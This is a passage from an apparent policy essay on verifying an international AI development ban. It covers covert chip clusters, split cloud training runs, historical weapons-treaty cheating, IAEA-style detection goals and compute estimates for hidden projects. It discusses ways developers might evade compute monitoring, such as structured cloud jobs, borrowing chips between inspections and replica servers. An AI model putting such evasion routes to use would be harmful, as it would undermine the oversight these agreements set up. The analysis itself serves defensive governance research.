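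Monitoring internet traffic is a poor way to find a network of small sites, because most traffic is encrypted and the sites would exchange no more data than many households do. Slower connections would make training much more expensive for such a network. In the simulator, reducing the speed from 100 to 10 megabits a second raises the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But nobody knows where the hidden sites are, so a government would have to slow the internet for everyone. Limiting connections is more practical at declared data centres, where Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the speed of the links out of each group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can send text to users but cannot exchange training results efficiently. Inspectors would have to lower that limit as distributed training comes to require less data to be exchanged.

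Chips that reported their own location would help much more, and if a large number suddenly stopped reporting, that alone would be a warning. But this check would miss a network built from older chips for as long as those chips kept working.

Tracing payments may be the best way to find a private network. Its operators have to buy chips, rent premises and pay staff, and banks already look for customers who split large payments into small ones to avoid reporting rules. When inspectors find a site, Rahman advises them to visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation. Newer training methods can tolerate the loss of a site, so closing one might only warn the people running the others.

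### Splitting work among cloud companies

A developer could also try to break the rules using chips that monitors already know about, by renting small amounts of computing power from several cloud companies and presenting one large training run as many unrelated jobs. Scher and Thiergart mention the name "structured training" for this, after a similar practice in banking.

Cloud companies are well placed to notice a training run that has been split into separate jobs. They can already estimate how many operations a customer's job performs, how much memory it uses and how much data it exchanges with the outside world, without reading the customer's code or data. Jobs that belong to one training run have to exchange results, so they should show related patterns of traffic and timing. If every company also checked its customers' identities and sent anonymised reports of large jobs to a central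 regulator, the regulator could look for jobs at different companies that appeared to belong to the same run.

This kind of detection is probably feasible given what companies can measure, but that assumes they all report honestly and the regulator sets the reporting threshold low enough to catch the pieces. A cloud company outside the agreement might report nothing, and a hidden site would have no cloud company to report on it.

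## How long did secret weapons programmes escape earlier agreements?

Inspectors and intelligence agencies have searched for forbidden weapons for more than fifty years. Nobody has yet had to search for a forbidden AI project, but the weapons record gives some idea of how often governments cheat and how long they go undetected.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. About 186 states have joined on a promise never to acquire such weapons, so roughly 4 percent of them are known to have cheated. None had a bomb while it was a member, although North Korea left in 2003 and tested one in 2006. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a much larger scale.

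In the table, the years hidden run from the start of the programme, or from the date the treaty took effect if that was later, until outsiders had solid evidence. Many start dates are approximate because investigators worked them out afterwards.

| Programme | Treaty broken | Began | Exposed | Years hidden | Progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Expanded from 1971 | 1989, by a defector | 14 | 40 to 50 sites |
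| Iraq, nuclear | NPT | Early 1980s | 1991, by inspectors after a lost war | About 10 | Close to a bomb |
| North Korea, plutonium | NPT | About 1989 | 1992, by routine inspectors | About 3 | More plutonium than it had declared |
| Libya, enrichment | NPT | Revived about 1995 | 2003, by intelligence on its suppliers | About 8 | Centrifuge parts, no working plant |
| Syria, Al Kibar reactor | NPT | About 2001 | 2007, by foreign intelligence | About 6 | Reactor nearly finished |
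| Iran, enrichment (Natanz) | NPT | 1985 | 2002, by an exile group | About 17 | Large plant under construction |
| Iran, enrichment (Fordow) | NPT | About 2006 | 2009, by Western intelligence | About 3 | Smaller plant under construction |

The median time before public exposure was eight years. Some intelligence agencies knew earlier, so a few programmes were actually detected sooner. Routine inspections exposed only the North Korean programme, where inspectors found within months of arriving that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Satellites helped confirm several of the others but exposed none on their own.

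### The Soviet biological programme

The United States ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the two superpowers then negotiated the final text of a ban and dropped a British proposal for on-site verification. At the end of 1971, a few months before the ban was signed, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, did much of the work. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and had at least seven or eight plants that could start producing thousands of tons within a year of an order.

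An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk partly exposed the programme in 1979, though Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* records that by about March 1980 most of an American intelligence committee saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme there. The State Department's own analysts agreed that weapons stocks were involved but thought the evidence of current production inadequate. The CIA also consulted the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who doubted that an accidental release had caused the deaths, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Meselson later led the study that settled the question, fifteen years after the outbreak. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

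Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. He revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which also cites an estimate of more than 40,000 staff. Western governments had rightly suspected a violation but badly underestimated its size. Under an AI agreement, a similar error could lead governments to estimate that a hidden cluster has 10,000 chips when it has 100,000.

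The case also suggests that large projects can keep secrets better than one might expect. If 40,000 people worked in the programme for 14 years before the first of them defected, each person had about a 1 in 560,000 chance of defecting in a given year, far below the 1 in 500 in the earlier example of a hidden data centre. At that rate, a project with 3,000 staff would have only a 0.5 percent chance of a defection each year. One defection gives only a rough estimate of the rate, and the Soviet Union made it very hard for anyone to leave. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, officials also classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons, because it was about to become illegal, and let very few people see the whole of it. Still, a closed state might keep an AI project secret in a similar way.

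The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after it was discovered. American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. According to Leitenberg, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

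Meanwhile, many people on the Soviet side believed that the Americans were cheating. Reporters from several countries had watched the United States destroy its stocks, but former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB had assured them the American programme continued. The usual story was that the work had moved to universities and private companies. An American double agent had told the Soviets this as part of a disinformation scheme that ran until 1971, though Leitenberg doubts that it influenced the Soviet decision to cheat. A government that stopped its AI work could meet the same disbelief, because showing inspectors an empty building doesn't prove that there isn't another one in use.

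### Why nuclear inspectors missed secret sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that NPT members without nuclear weapons do not acquire them. Under its original system, which dates from the early 1970s, states declared their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors checked the declarations. These checks have worked very well. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under these safeguards.

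States that wanted a bomb built separate, secret facilities. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The negotiators had apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plants, that most countries could not build a complete production chain, and that governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked. Iraq proved the first assumption wrong, and the other two became less true over time.

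After the Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to building a nuclear weapon, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit many more places and take samples there. Each state had to accept it separately, so coverage grew slowly. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapon while the protocol applied to it. Inspectors found traces of processed uranium at three undeclared sites there, which is encouraging but is only one case. Checks under the protocol can also remain unfinished for a long time. For 2021, the agency had not finished checking for undeclared activity in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol in force.

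*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the IAEA with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment sites in the early 2000s, while Baker counts them among the agency's failures. Both accounts are partly right. An exile group publicly disclosed the Natanz site, and inspectors then went there and established what Iran had been doing. Baker thinks the IAEA needs tips from intelligence agencies. But an intelligence agency's accusation carries more weight abroad once international inspectors have confirmed it.

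Plans for AI agreements may be repeating the early nuclear mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling chips that monitors already know about than on finding hidden ones. To address this gap, Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's checks of building designs, so that a declared data centre cannot contain a hidden room full of undeclared chips. These checks would help against a repeat of Iraq's trick, but they would not help find a secret data centre elsewhere.

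### Programmes that nobody found

The record omits any programmes that were never discovered, so it makes detection look faster and more reliable than it was.

Baker gives two reasons why few nuclear programmes are likely to remain unknown. First, governments want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which both depend on others knowing about the weapons. Of the ten states that have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. Second, new leaders tend to reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened in South Africa. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a government could use a secret model for research, spying or hacking without telling anyone, and announcing the model might provoke an attack before the government had gained much from it.

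As a rough estimate, if every hidden programme had the same chance of exposure each year, a median delay of eight years before discovery would imply a chance of about 8 percent a year. An AI project that needed two years would then have an 84 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one that needed five years would have a 65 percent chance. Any programmes that were never discovered would make the real yearly chance of exposure lower. An AI agreement with strong inspections from the start might do better than this record, most of which comes from systems with little searching for secret sites.

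### How the IAEA decides what it must catch

The IAEA's inspection goals have two parts, a quantity and a time limit, and do not require accounting for every gram of uranium. The IAEA defines the quantity, called a "significant quantity", as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing.

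The time limit depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Starting material | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
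| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match these conversion times. According to Baker, inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive materials. Inspectors have to catch both a state that takes a whole significant quantity at once and one that takes a little at a time over a year.

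Critics think these standards are too lax. Some argue that a state could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half of the official quantity, and others that modern enrichment has made the time limits too long. Even so, inspectors use the standards to decide how often to visit and how many containers to test, and member states can see from them how much uncertainty they have accepted.

### What would count as a significant quantity of chips?

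An AI agreement could set its goals in a similar way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* asks for warning that is early, meaning before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, and reliable, meaning that monitors would very probably catch a violation. To turn this into a number of chips, one has to decide what size of training run the monitors must prevent:

*significant quantity = FLOP in the forbidden run ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds before detection)*

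At a useful rate of 990 trillion operations a second per H100e, the results are roughly as follows.

| Forbidden run | Detection within a month | Within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 380 H100e | 130 H100e | 32 H100e |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,800 H100e | 1,300 H100e | 320 H100e |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 38,000 H100e | 13,000 H100e | 3,200 H100e |

To prevent any run above the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors who take up to three months to notice missing chips would have to be able to detect the loss of just 130 H100e. MIRI's lowest guess for the hidden stock, 10,000 H100e, is almost 80 times as much, so the agreement would fail to meet this goal from the first day. Preventing runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier, but monitors could adopt that goal only if they believed that smaller runs were fairly safe.

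The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb falls within a fairly narrow range set by physics, but the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model depends on the developer's methods. Monitors would have to revise their detection goal as those methods improved.

A chip can also do forbidden work and then go back to its rack, whereas plutonium in a secret bomb stays missing from the declared stock. If inspectors counted chips every three months, an operator could in principle borrow some the day after one count, finish a run, and return them before the next. Inspectors would therefore also need to check continuously where chips are or what they are doing. The IAEA already watches for a related trick, in which a state borrows material from one facility to fill a gap at another during an inspection. It also looks for dummy fuel, the nuclear counterpart of the replica servers in the Supermicro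 case.

### Three inspections or seven

Even with a clear goal, governments have to agree on how much checking is enough. The United States and the Soviet Union never did in the talks on a nuclear test ban between 1958 and 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies.

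According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, in reply to an American suggestion of 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961. A misunderstanding revived the subject in late 1962. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviets thought he had offered two to four, and Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept. By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their request to seven, but the Soviets would accept no more than three.

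*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. Suppose 100 tremors a year had looked suspicious, ten of them had been secret tests, and inspectors had chosen sites at random. Three visits would have had a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits a 53 percent chance. Seven is clearly better, but a government that demanded near certainty would have rejected both numbers, and one that thought a few small tests harmless might have accepted either.

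The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that both sides had made tacit admissions, the Americans that a treaty needed few inspections, since they asked for only seven, and the Soviets that a few inspectors would do them no harm, since they offered three. But in July Khrushchev told the Western negotiators that he would allow none. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. Underground testing continued, and within weeks American agencies were preparing a series of more powerful tests.

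Negotiators on AI could likewise exempt whatever they could not check, such as small clusters or secret military sites. That might be the only agreement available, but developers who wanted to continue could move their work to the exempt clusters and sites.

Daley adds that better monitoring can make agreement harder, because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets. As AI gets better at analysing what inspectors collect, each visit reveals more about compliance but also more secrets. Daley is discussing a modest deal in which the two countries only declare their large training runs. The problem would be worse under a ban, because each side would want much more certainty that the other was complying.

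### How far the comparison holds

Chips are in some respects easier to control than nuclear material. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number. At a plant that processes uranium or plutonium in bulk, records and measurements always differ slightly, and a state can hide a small theft within that difference. Chip production also depends on only a few plants, so Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could track every new chip. If that failed, they think governments could halt production.

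Baker is cautiously optimistic for a different reason. States have already accepted inspections of sensitive sites, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear missiles were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large AI data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards do, and the IAEA spent only about $150 million on verification in 2022. But the argument applies only to chips that inspectors can reach. It also depends on engineers first developing secure ways to check what a chip has done, and on ordinary computer chips not offering a way round the rules.

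The comparison is weaker for chips they cannot reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats power monitoring as equivalent to the IAEA's environmental sampling, but electricity is much poorer evidence. Uranium particles can stay in a building long after the equipment has gone, and an innocent factory should not contain them. A data centre uses the same electricity as many other businesses, and once the owner has removed the chips, nothing in the building shows what they computed. A worldwide network of about 300 stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but a training run does not end with anything like a nuclear explosion that could be detected in this way.

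Legal uses of AI chips also make secret projects harder to identify. A state rarely has a peaceful reason to hide a nuclear plant, so finding a hidden one is strong evidence of a weapons programme. A hidden AI cluster is weaker evidence, because companies have many innocent reasons to run AI chips and some to keep quiet about them. A strict register would help, since any unregistered cluster would itself be a violation.

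A single failure may also matter more in AI. A few hidden missiles would have made little difference to the balance between two countries with thousands each, so both could accept some doubt. Daley notes that AI may lack this parity if one successful project could give its owner a lasting lead. In that case governments would need a lower chance of failure than arms control has usually offered, and they would need it in less time than the decades it took to build the nuclear system.

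The Soviet biological programme is probably a better guide to a hidden AI project than the nuclear cases are. Its laboratories could pass for civilian ones, they gave off no radiation that would reveal them, and foreign analysts could not tell from outside how much work was going on. But the biological treaty had no inspectors and no register of equipment, so an AI agreement that counted chips should do better. Its advantage would be smallest against a project whose chips had never been registered.

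## What could a hidden project build with the chips it has?

Even a project that nobody finds can only do as much as its hardware allows. The size of the largest training run it could manage is a simple product:

*FLOP = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the training software uses. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so 40 percent is a reasonable figure. An H100's top 16-bit speed is 990 trillion operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year and 500,000 would perform about 6 × 10²⁷.

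These figures are cautious. The earlier calculation of how fast 16 chips would reach the MIRI thresholds assumed training 2.5 times as fast, by a team that uses 8-bit format and half of the available speed. The table shows figures for both speeds.

| Hidden chips (H100e) | FLOP in a year, 16-bit at 40% | FLOP in a year, 8-bit at 50% | 16-bit figure as a multiple of MIRI's ceiling (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
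| 16 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 120 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1,200 |
| 500,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 6,200 |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could do a training run of either size in about two weeks, and one as large as GPT-4's estimated run in two months.

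The compute used in the largest training runs is harder to estimate because the leading companies rarely publish it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) implies that frontier models in 2025 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Frontier runs have grown about fourfold a year, so the largest of 2026 may have been around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the cautious rate, a run of that size would take about three years on 10,000 chips, about four months on 100,000, and a little over three weeks on 500,000.

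A hidden project with 10,000 H100e, the bottom of MIRI's range for the hidden stock, could break the agreement's rules many times over but could not keep up with the largest legal training runs of 2026. A project at the top of the range could do both. These comparisons don't show whether the result would be dangerous, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

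### Why one large run is not enough

A project that repeated somebody else's training run would get a model about as good as the existing one. To build a better one, its researchers would have to find better methods. A researcher may have dozens of promising ideas and would have to train many small models to learn which ones work. The project would therefore need chips to test ideas, train the main model, and run finished models that help with the research.

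AI labour is probably the easiest of the three to supply. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text). If the model has 100 billion active parameters and the chips run at only 10 percent utilisation, each H100 handles about 500 tokens a second, enough for ten AI researchers working at 50 tokens a second each. A project that set aside 100,000 of its 500,000 chips for this would have a million AI researchers.

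Those million researchers would share the other 400,000 chips, less than half a chip each, for all their experiments and for training the next model. They could plan more carefully and waste fewer experiments, which might help a great deal, but doubling the number of researchers would not double the number of results.

### The argument for more than a decade

Plan A relies on this shortage of chips. In its scenario, the covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e. The world has 200 million, and roughly half are used for AI research and development. The legal developers therefore have 200 times as much computing power for research as the covert project has in total.

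A member of the team summarised the supplement's reasoning in the discussion of the launch post. Compute is a key driver of progress, so a project with so much less of it should move far more slowly. The main uncertainty is how much the project can learn from everyone else, since methods can leak to it much more easily than chips can. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team concluded that it would take "somewhere north of a decade" before the project's AI could set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI far faster than people could. The blog gives this figure for a project that uses the 1.5 percent of chips that monitors fail to find, probably about 3 million H100e, or six times as many as in the scenario.

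A simple model shows how much the conclusion depends on one assumption. Suppose the legal developers would need one year to reach some milestone. The time a covert project needs to reach it alone is then:

*years = (legal research chips ÷ hidden chips)ᵃ*

The exponent *a* measures how strongly the speed of research depends on chips. If *a* were 1, halving the chips would halve the speed, and the project in the scenario would take 200 years. The true value is probably lower, because researchers run their most promising experiments first and each extra chip adds less than the one before. The table uses three illustrative values and 100 million legal research chips.

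| Hidden chips (H100e) | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 years | 32 years | 126 years |
| 500,000 | 5 years | 14 years | 41 years |
| 1.5 million | 4 years | 8 years | 19 years |
| 3 million | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |

In Plan A, the deal comes in 2029 and superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, so about one year of work remains. With 500,000 chips and an exponent of 0.5, the model gives 14 years, which fits the team's conclusion, but with an exponent of 0.3 it gives only five. A project with 3 million chips would take more than a decade only if research depended quite strongly on chips. The model leaves out leaks, which would shorten all of these times, and it treats the hidden stock as fixed, though some chips would break.

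A member of the team wrote that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal came after the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as the full automation of coding. A project that began with such a system would have less left to discover and could do more of the remaining research without people. In the scenario, the deal comes one year before that point. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so a real deal in 2029 could easily come after it.

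The team's estimate only has to hold for about eleven years, because in the scenario governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Their confidence comes from reliable lie detectors and better ways to check what chips are doing. If "north of a decade" means twelve years, the margin is about a year, and if the true figure is five, the estimate falls about six years short.

### Starting from a public model

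A hidden project could start by downloading a model instead of training its own. The best models with public weights are only months behind the best closed models available to the public, though they are further behind the stronger models that leading companies have not released. Anyone with enough chips to run a leading model with public weights gets the benefit of a very expensive training run for free.

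At the cautious rate, sixteen H100s would take about six months to use up the 10²³ FLOP of further training that the MIRI draft allows on existing models. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would take seven hours, and one of 500,000 would take less than ten minutes. The limit would therefore do little to stop a large hidden project from improving a public model, though the project would still need the right data and methods.

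A project can also get more out of a model without further training, by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Scher and colleagues describe this approach, which they date to OpenAI's o-series of models, as an early sign that large training runs may become less important. They also warn that controls on training are no longer enough once somebody has trained a model that can do serious harm when run, or that can substantially automate AI development. Governments would then have to control who runs the model, which is more invasive. If its weights were public, they could control its use only on chips they knew about.

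Public models help some sponsors much more than others. A government with a leading AI company on its territory could probably obtain that company's models anyway. A cartel, a small non-party state or a rogue agency could not, so downloading a public model would replace years of work and a large team of specialists.

A hidden project that could not recruit many experts could also use a public AI model for part of their work, though it would still need people who could judge the results. MIRI's guess about how much losing the best 500 researchers would slow progress assumed that people still did most of the research. That assumption is out of date, because by December 2026 AI systems were doing most of the coding and a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

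This weakens MIRI's case more than Plan A's, because MIRI's relies partly on the shortage of people. Plan A expects a covert project to use AI systems as researchers and bases its estimate on the shortage of chips.

### Discoveries that need few chips

Both arguments would be weaker if researchers could make important discoveries on very little hardware. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, tested this by cataloguing 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were based on. All of them concern pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. For each innovation, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

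Many of the numbers are tiny. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, including comparisons with alternative versions. The researchers trained each model on a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Sixteen H100s could repeat all the experiments in under two hours.

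Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation to test, because they produce mathematically identical results more efficiently. Some still required many chips. ZeRO, a way of dividing the data structures used to train a model among chips, needed negligible computation, but its developers tested it on hardware equal to about 50 H100s. An agreement that capped only the number of operations would not have stopped that work, but a cap on cluster size might have.

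Barnett then tested the innovations against various caps. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit on total operations equal to the training of GPT-2, a 2019 model. MIRI's two-thirds figure for innovations that used less hardware than 16 H100s comes from this study. On MIRI's reading, about two-thirds also used less than 10²² FLOP. Even perfect enforcement of the draft's chip rules would therefore block only about a third of such discoveries.

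The study probably understates the compute needed for such discoveries in some ways and overstates it in others. It counts only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts, which may have used far more compute. It also leaves out the earlier work that each discovery built on and most of the later work that confirmed it in larger models. It doesn't cover closed models or the later stages of training. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to save compute. Under a strict cap, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that need little compute to test.

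The computation needed for innovations is also rising. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of computation, the FLOP used grew about 2.5 times a year and hardware speed about 2.1 times. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. An owner of 16 H100s would need about five years for one such set of experiments, so the draft's cluster limit would start to constrain this research. A hidden project with 10,000 chips could finish the same experiments in three days.

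Small experiments therefore matter most to people who have only small clusters, including scientists who work openly in non-party states. A large hidden project's progress depends on how many ideas it can test and how many it must test before it finds what it needs. A discovery made with little compute may also take much more compute to confirm, because some methods that work in a small model fail in a large one. The Plan A team's claim that compute drives progress is compatible with Barnett's data if most of the compute goes to failed ideas and confirmation, but Barnett's study did not measure either.

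### Restricting the research itself

The MIRI draft restricts research that makes AI more capable, reduces the compute it needs, or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about this and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they think leaving it unrestricted would be worse, because progress in methods would gradually undo the limits on chips.

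MIRI suggests several ways to check compliance, including placing auditors inside organisations that used to do frontier research. After an agreement, for example, OpenAI might only build products from existing models, and the United States and China would each station a few people there to confirm this. Nuclear power is a precedent, since every American plant has two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

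Under the draft, inspectors would check the code for training runs above 10²² FLOP against a list of approved techniques, probably with automated tools. The list would include all the major methods known when the agreement began, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. A covert project therefore couldn't test its discoveries at scale on declared chips without revealing itself. It could still test them on hidden chips, so the list would help most against projects with many good researchers and little hardware.

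Monitors could also watch the researchers. MIRI thinks it would not be very hard to make sure that 500 named people are not doing forbidden work. Monitors could interview them periodically and notice if several disappeared from their usual jobs. But the number of people to watch depends on how broadly the group is defined. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for relevant hardware companies, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. If AI systems take over more of the research, a sponsor could staff a hidden project with people from the larger groups, which are too big for monitors to watch each person.

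All three methods require a definition of forbidden research, and MIRI admits that it does not yet have a good one. FlashAttention, one of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, shows why such a definition is hard to write. It computes the same result as older software while moving less data in and out of memory. A company that sells access to existing models would want it because it lowers the cost of each answer, but it also lowers the cost of training a stronger model. If the rules allowed such work, the compute needed for dangerous training would keep falling, but banning it would stop a good deal of ordinary engineering.

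Staff at a product company constantly adjust how models run, compare versions and write software to make the models faster. Every day, an auditor would have to decide which of this work improved a product and which was research, probably with less technical knowledge than the people doing it. Monitors could handle the easy cases by forbidding particular activities, such as training models with new architectures, but a determined company would shift its research to whatever the rules did not cover.

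### What if a far cheaper method exists?

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that powerful AI will keep needing large amounts of compute. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on what he calls brain-like AI, disputes this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Its subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to an older scenario in which a small team with very little compute builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace today's language models, and thinks its arrival depends mainly on researchers who work on toy models and publish their results. In his view, once they had developed the new method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could probably use it to train a superintelligence from scratch.

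The human brain makes the idea more plausible. A reader of the Plan A supplement used the estimate that running a brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the speed of one H100. Twenty-five years of learning at that rate would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the MIRI ceiling. If somebody found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, 16 H100s could complete the training in about four years at the cautious rate. The reader pointed out that a project with more chips could run such a brain 100 times faster and complete the 25 years of learning in three months.

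This comparison is very rough. Nobody knows how many computer operations a brain's activity is equivalent to, and much of a brain's ability comes from evolution rather than individual learning. The comparison shows only that known facts do not rule out a method that needs very little computing power. It does not show whether anyone is close to finding one.

The usual reply is that progress depends on scale. In the discussion of the launch post, one participant estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute, and concluded that a small laboratory was unlikely to discover a method that needed little hardware. This could mean that researchers need a lot of compute to make the discoveries, or that the discoveries save a lot of compute only in large runs. Barnett's data count against the first reading, at least for the initial experiments. The second would be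 reassuring about small projects, because a team with few chips would gain much less than a frontier company from a method that saved, for example, half the compute in a small run and nine-tenths in a very large one.

But both readings describe improvements to the kind of AI that companies build now. Byrnes is predicting a different kind, so the past ten years of progress may be weak evidence about it. The largest jump that Scher and colleagues mention is the transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Matching a frontier run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16 H100s running for a year would require a cut by a factor of about 2,000, or nearly four successive jumps as large as the transformer. That would be unprecedented, though a hidden project with 500,000 chips could benefit greatly from a single jump of ordinary size.

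Another participant objected that an AI able to learn like a brain would still be limited if the model were too small. They withdrew the objection after noticing that legal developers keep adding chips under Plan A, so a sudden breakthrough would arrive in a world with far more hardware to run it on. The objection also fails for a large hidden project. If the reader's estimate of the brain is anywhere near right, half a million H100s could run a very large number of models of that size.

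Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not be robust if a method that needed much less compute succeeded. The Plan A team also concedes that any covert project could use a new type of AI as soon as it was published, and that nobody could then take it back. The team hopes to make this less likely by steering companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training exercises, software designed together with particular hardware, and methods that work only at large scale. A new architecture or a better training rule is easier to copy because a short paper can describe it.

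Monitors would struggle to anticipate the kind of breakthrough Byrnes describes. Steady progress gives governments some warning, because they can see the required compute falling from year to year, but a sudden jump might give them none, particularly if a hidden team made the discovery and had no reason to announce it.

### Running a shadow project

Some people who responded to MIRI's proposal worried that a halt would leave governments with no idea what a covert project could achieve. They suggested that the international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project. It would have only as many chips as the authorities thought a covert project might have, and its progress would show roughly how far a real covert project could have got. If the shadow team found a way to train a dangerous model with 50,000 chips, the parties would know they had to search for smaller clusters.

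MIRI is undecided about the idea. Its researchers sometimes see it as a proposal that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", because the authorities would be doing the very research that the agreement exists to prevent, perhaps in pursuit of a project that doesn't exist. At other times, they compare it to the tests in which companies pay people to try to hack them. MIRI also points out that if international supervision could make the development of superintelligence safe, governments would not need a halt. But it dislikes the alternative too, because uncertainty about a covert project would grow over the years or decades of the agreement.

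The results might also be hard to interpret. The authorities would have to guess the number of hidden chips, and MIRI's range is 10,000 to 500,000. If a shadow team failed with 50,000 chips, the authorities would learn little about what a covert project could do with ten times as many, or with researchers who had a better idea. Success would be more informative but also more dangerous, since a member of the team could leak the method to the kind of project the team was meant to imitate.

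The authorities could reduce the danger by letting the team test new methods only on small models and estimate from the results how much compute each would save in a larger one. But they would learn least about methods that help only at large scale.

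## Does the remaining risk shrink or grow over the years?

If 100,000 chips are hidden when an agreement takes effect, some will break over the next ten years and inspectors may find others, but by then whoever holds the rest may be able to do much more with each one.

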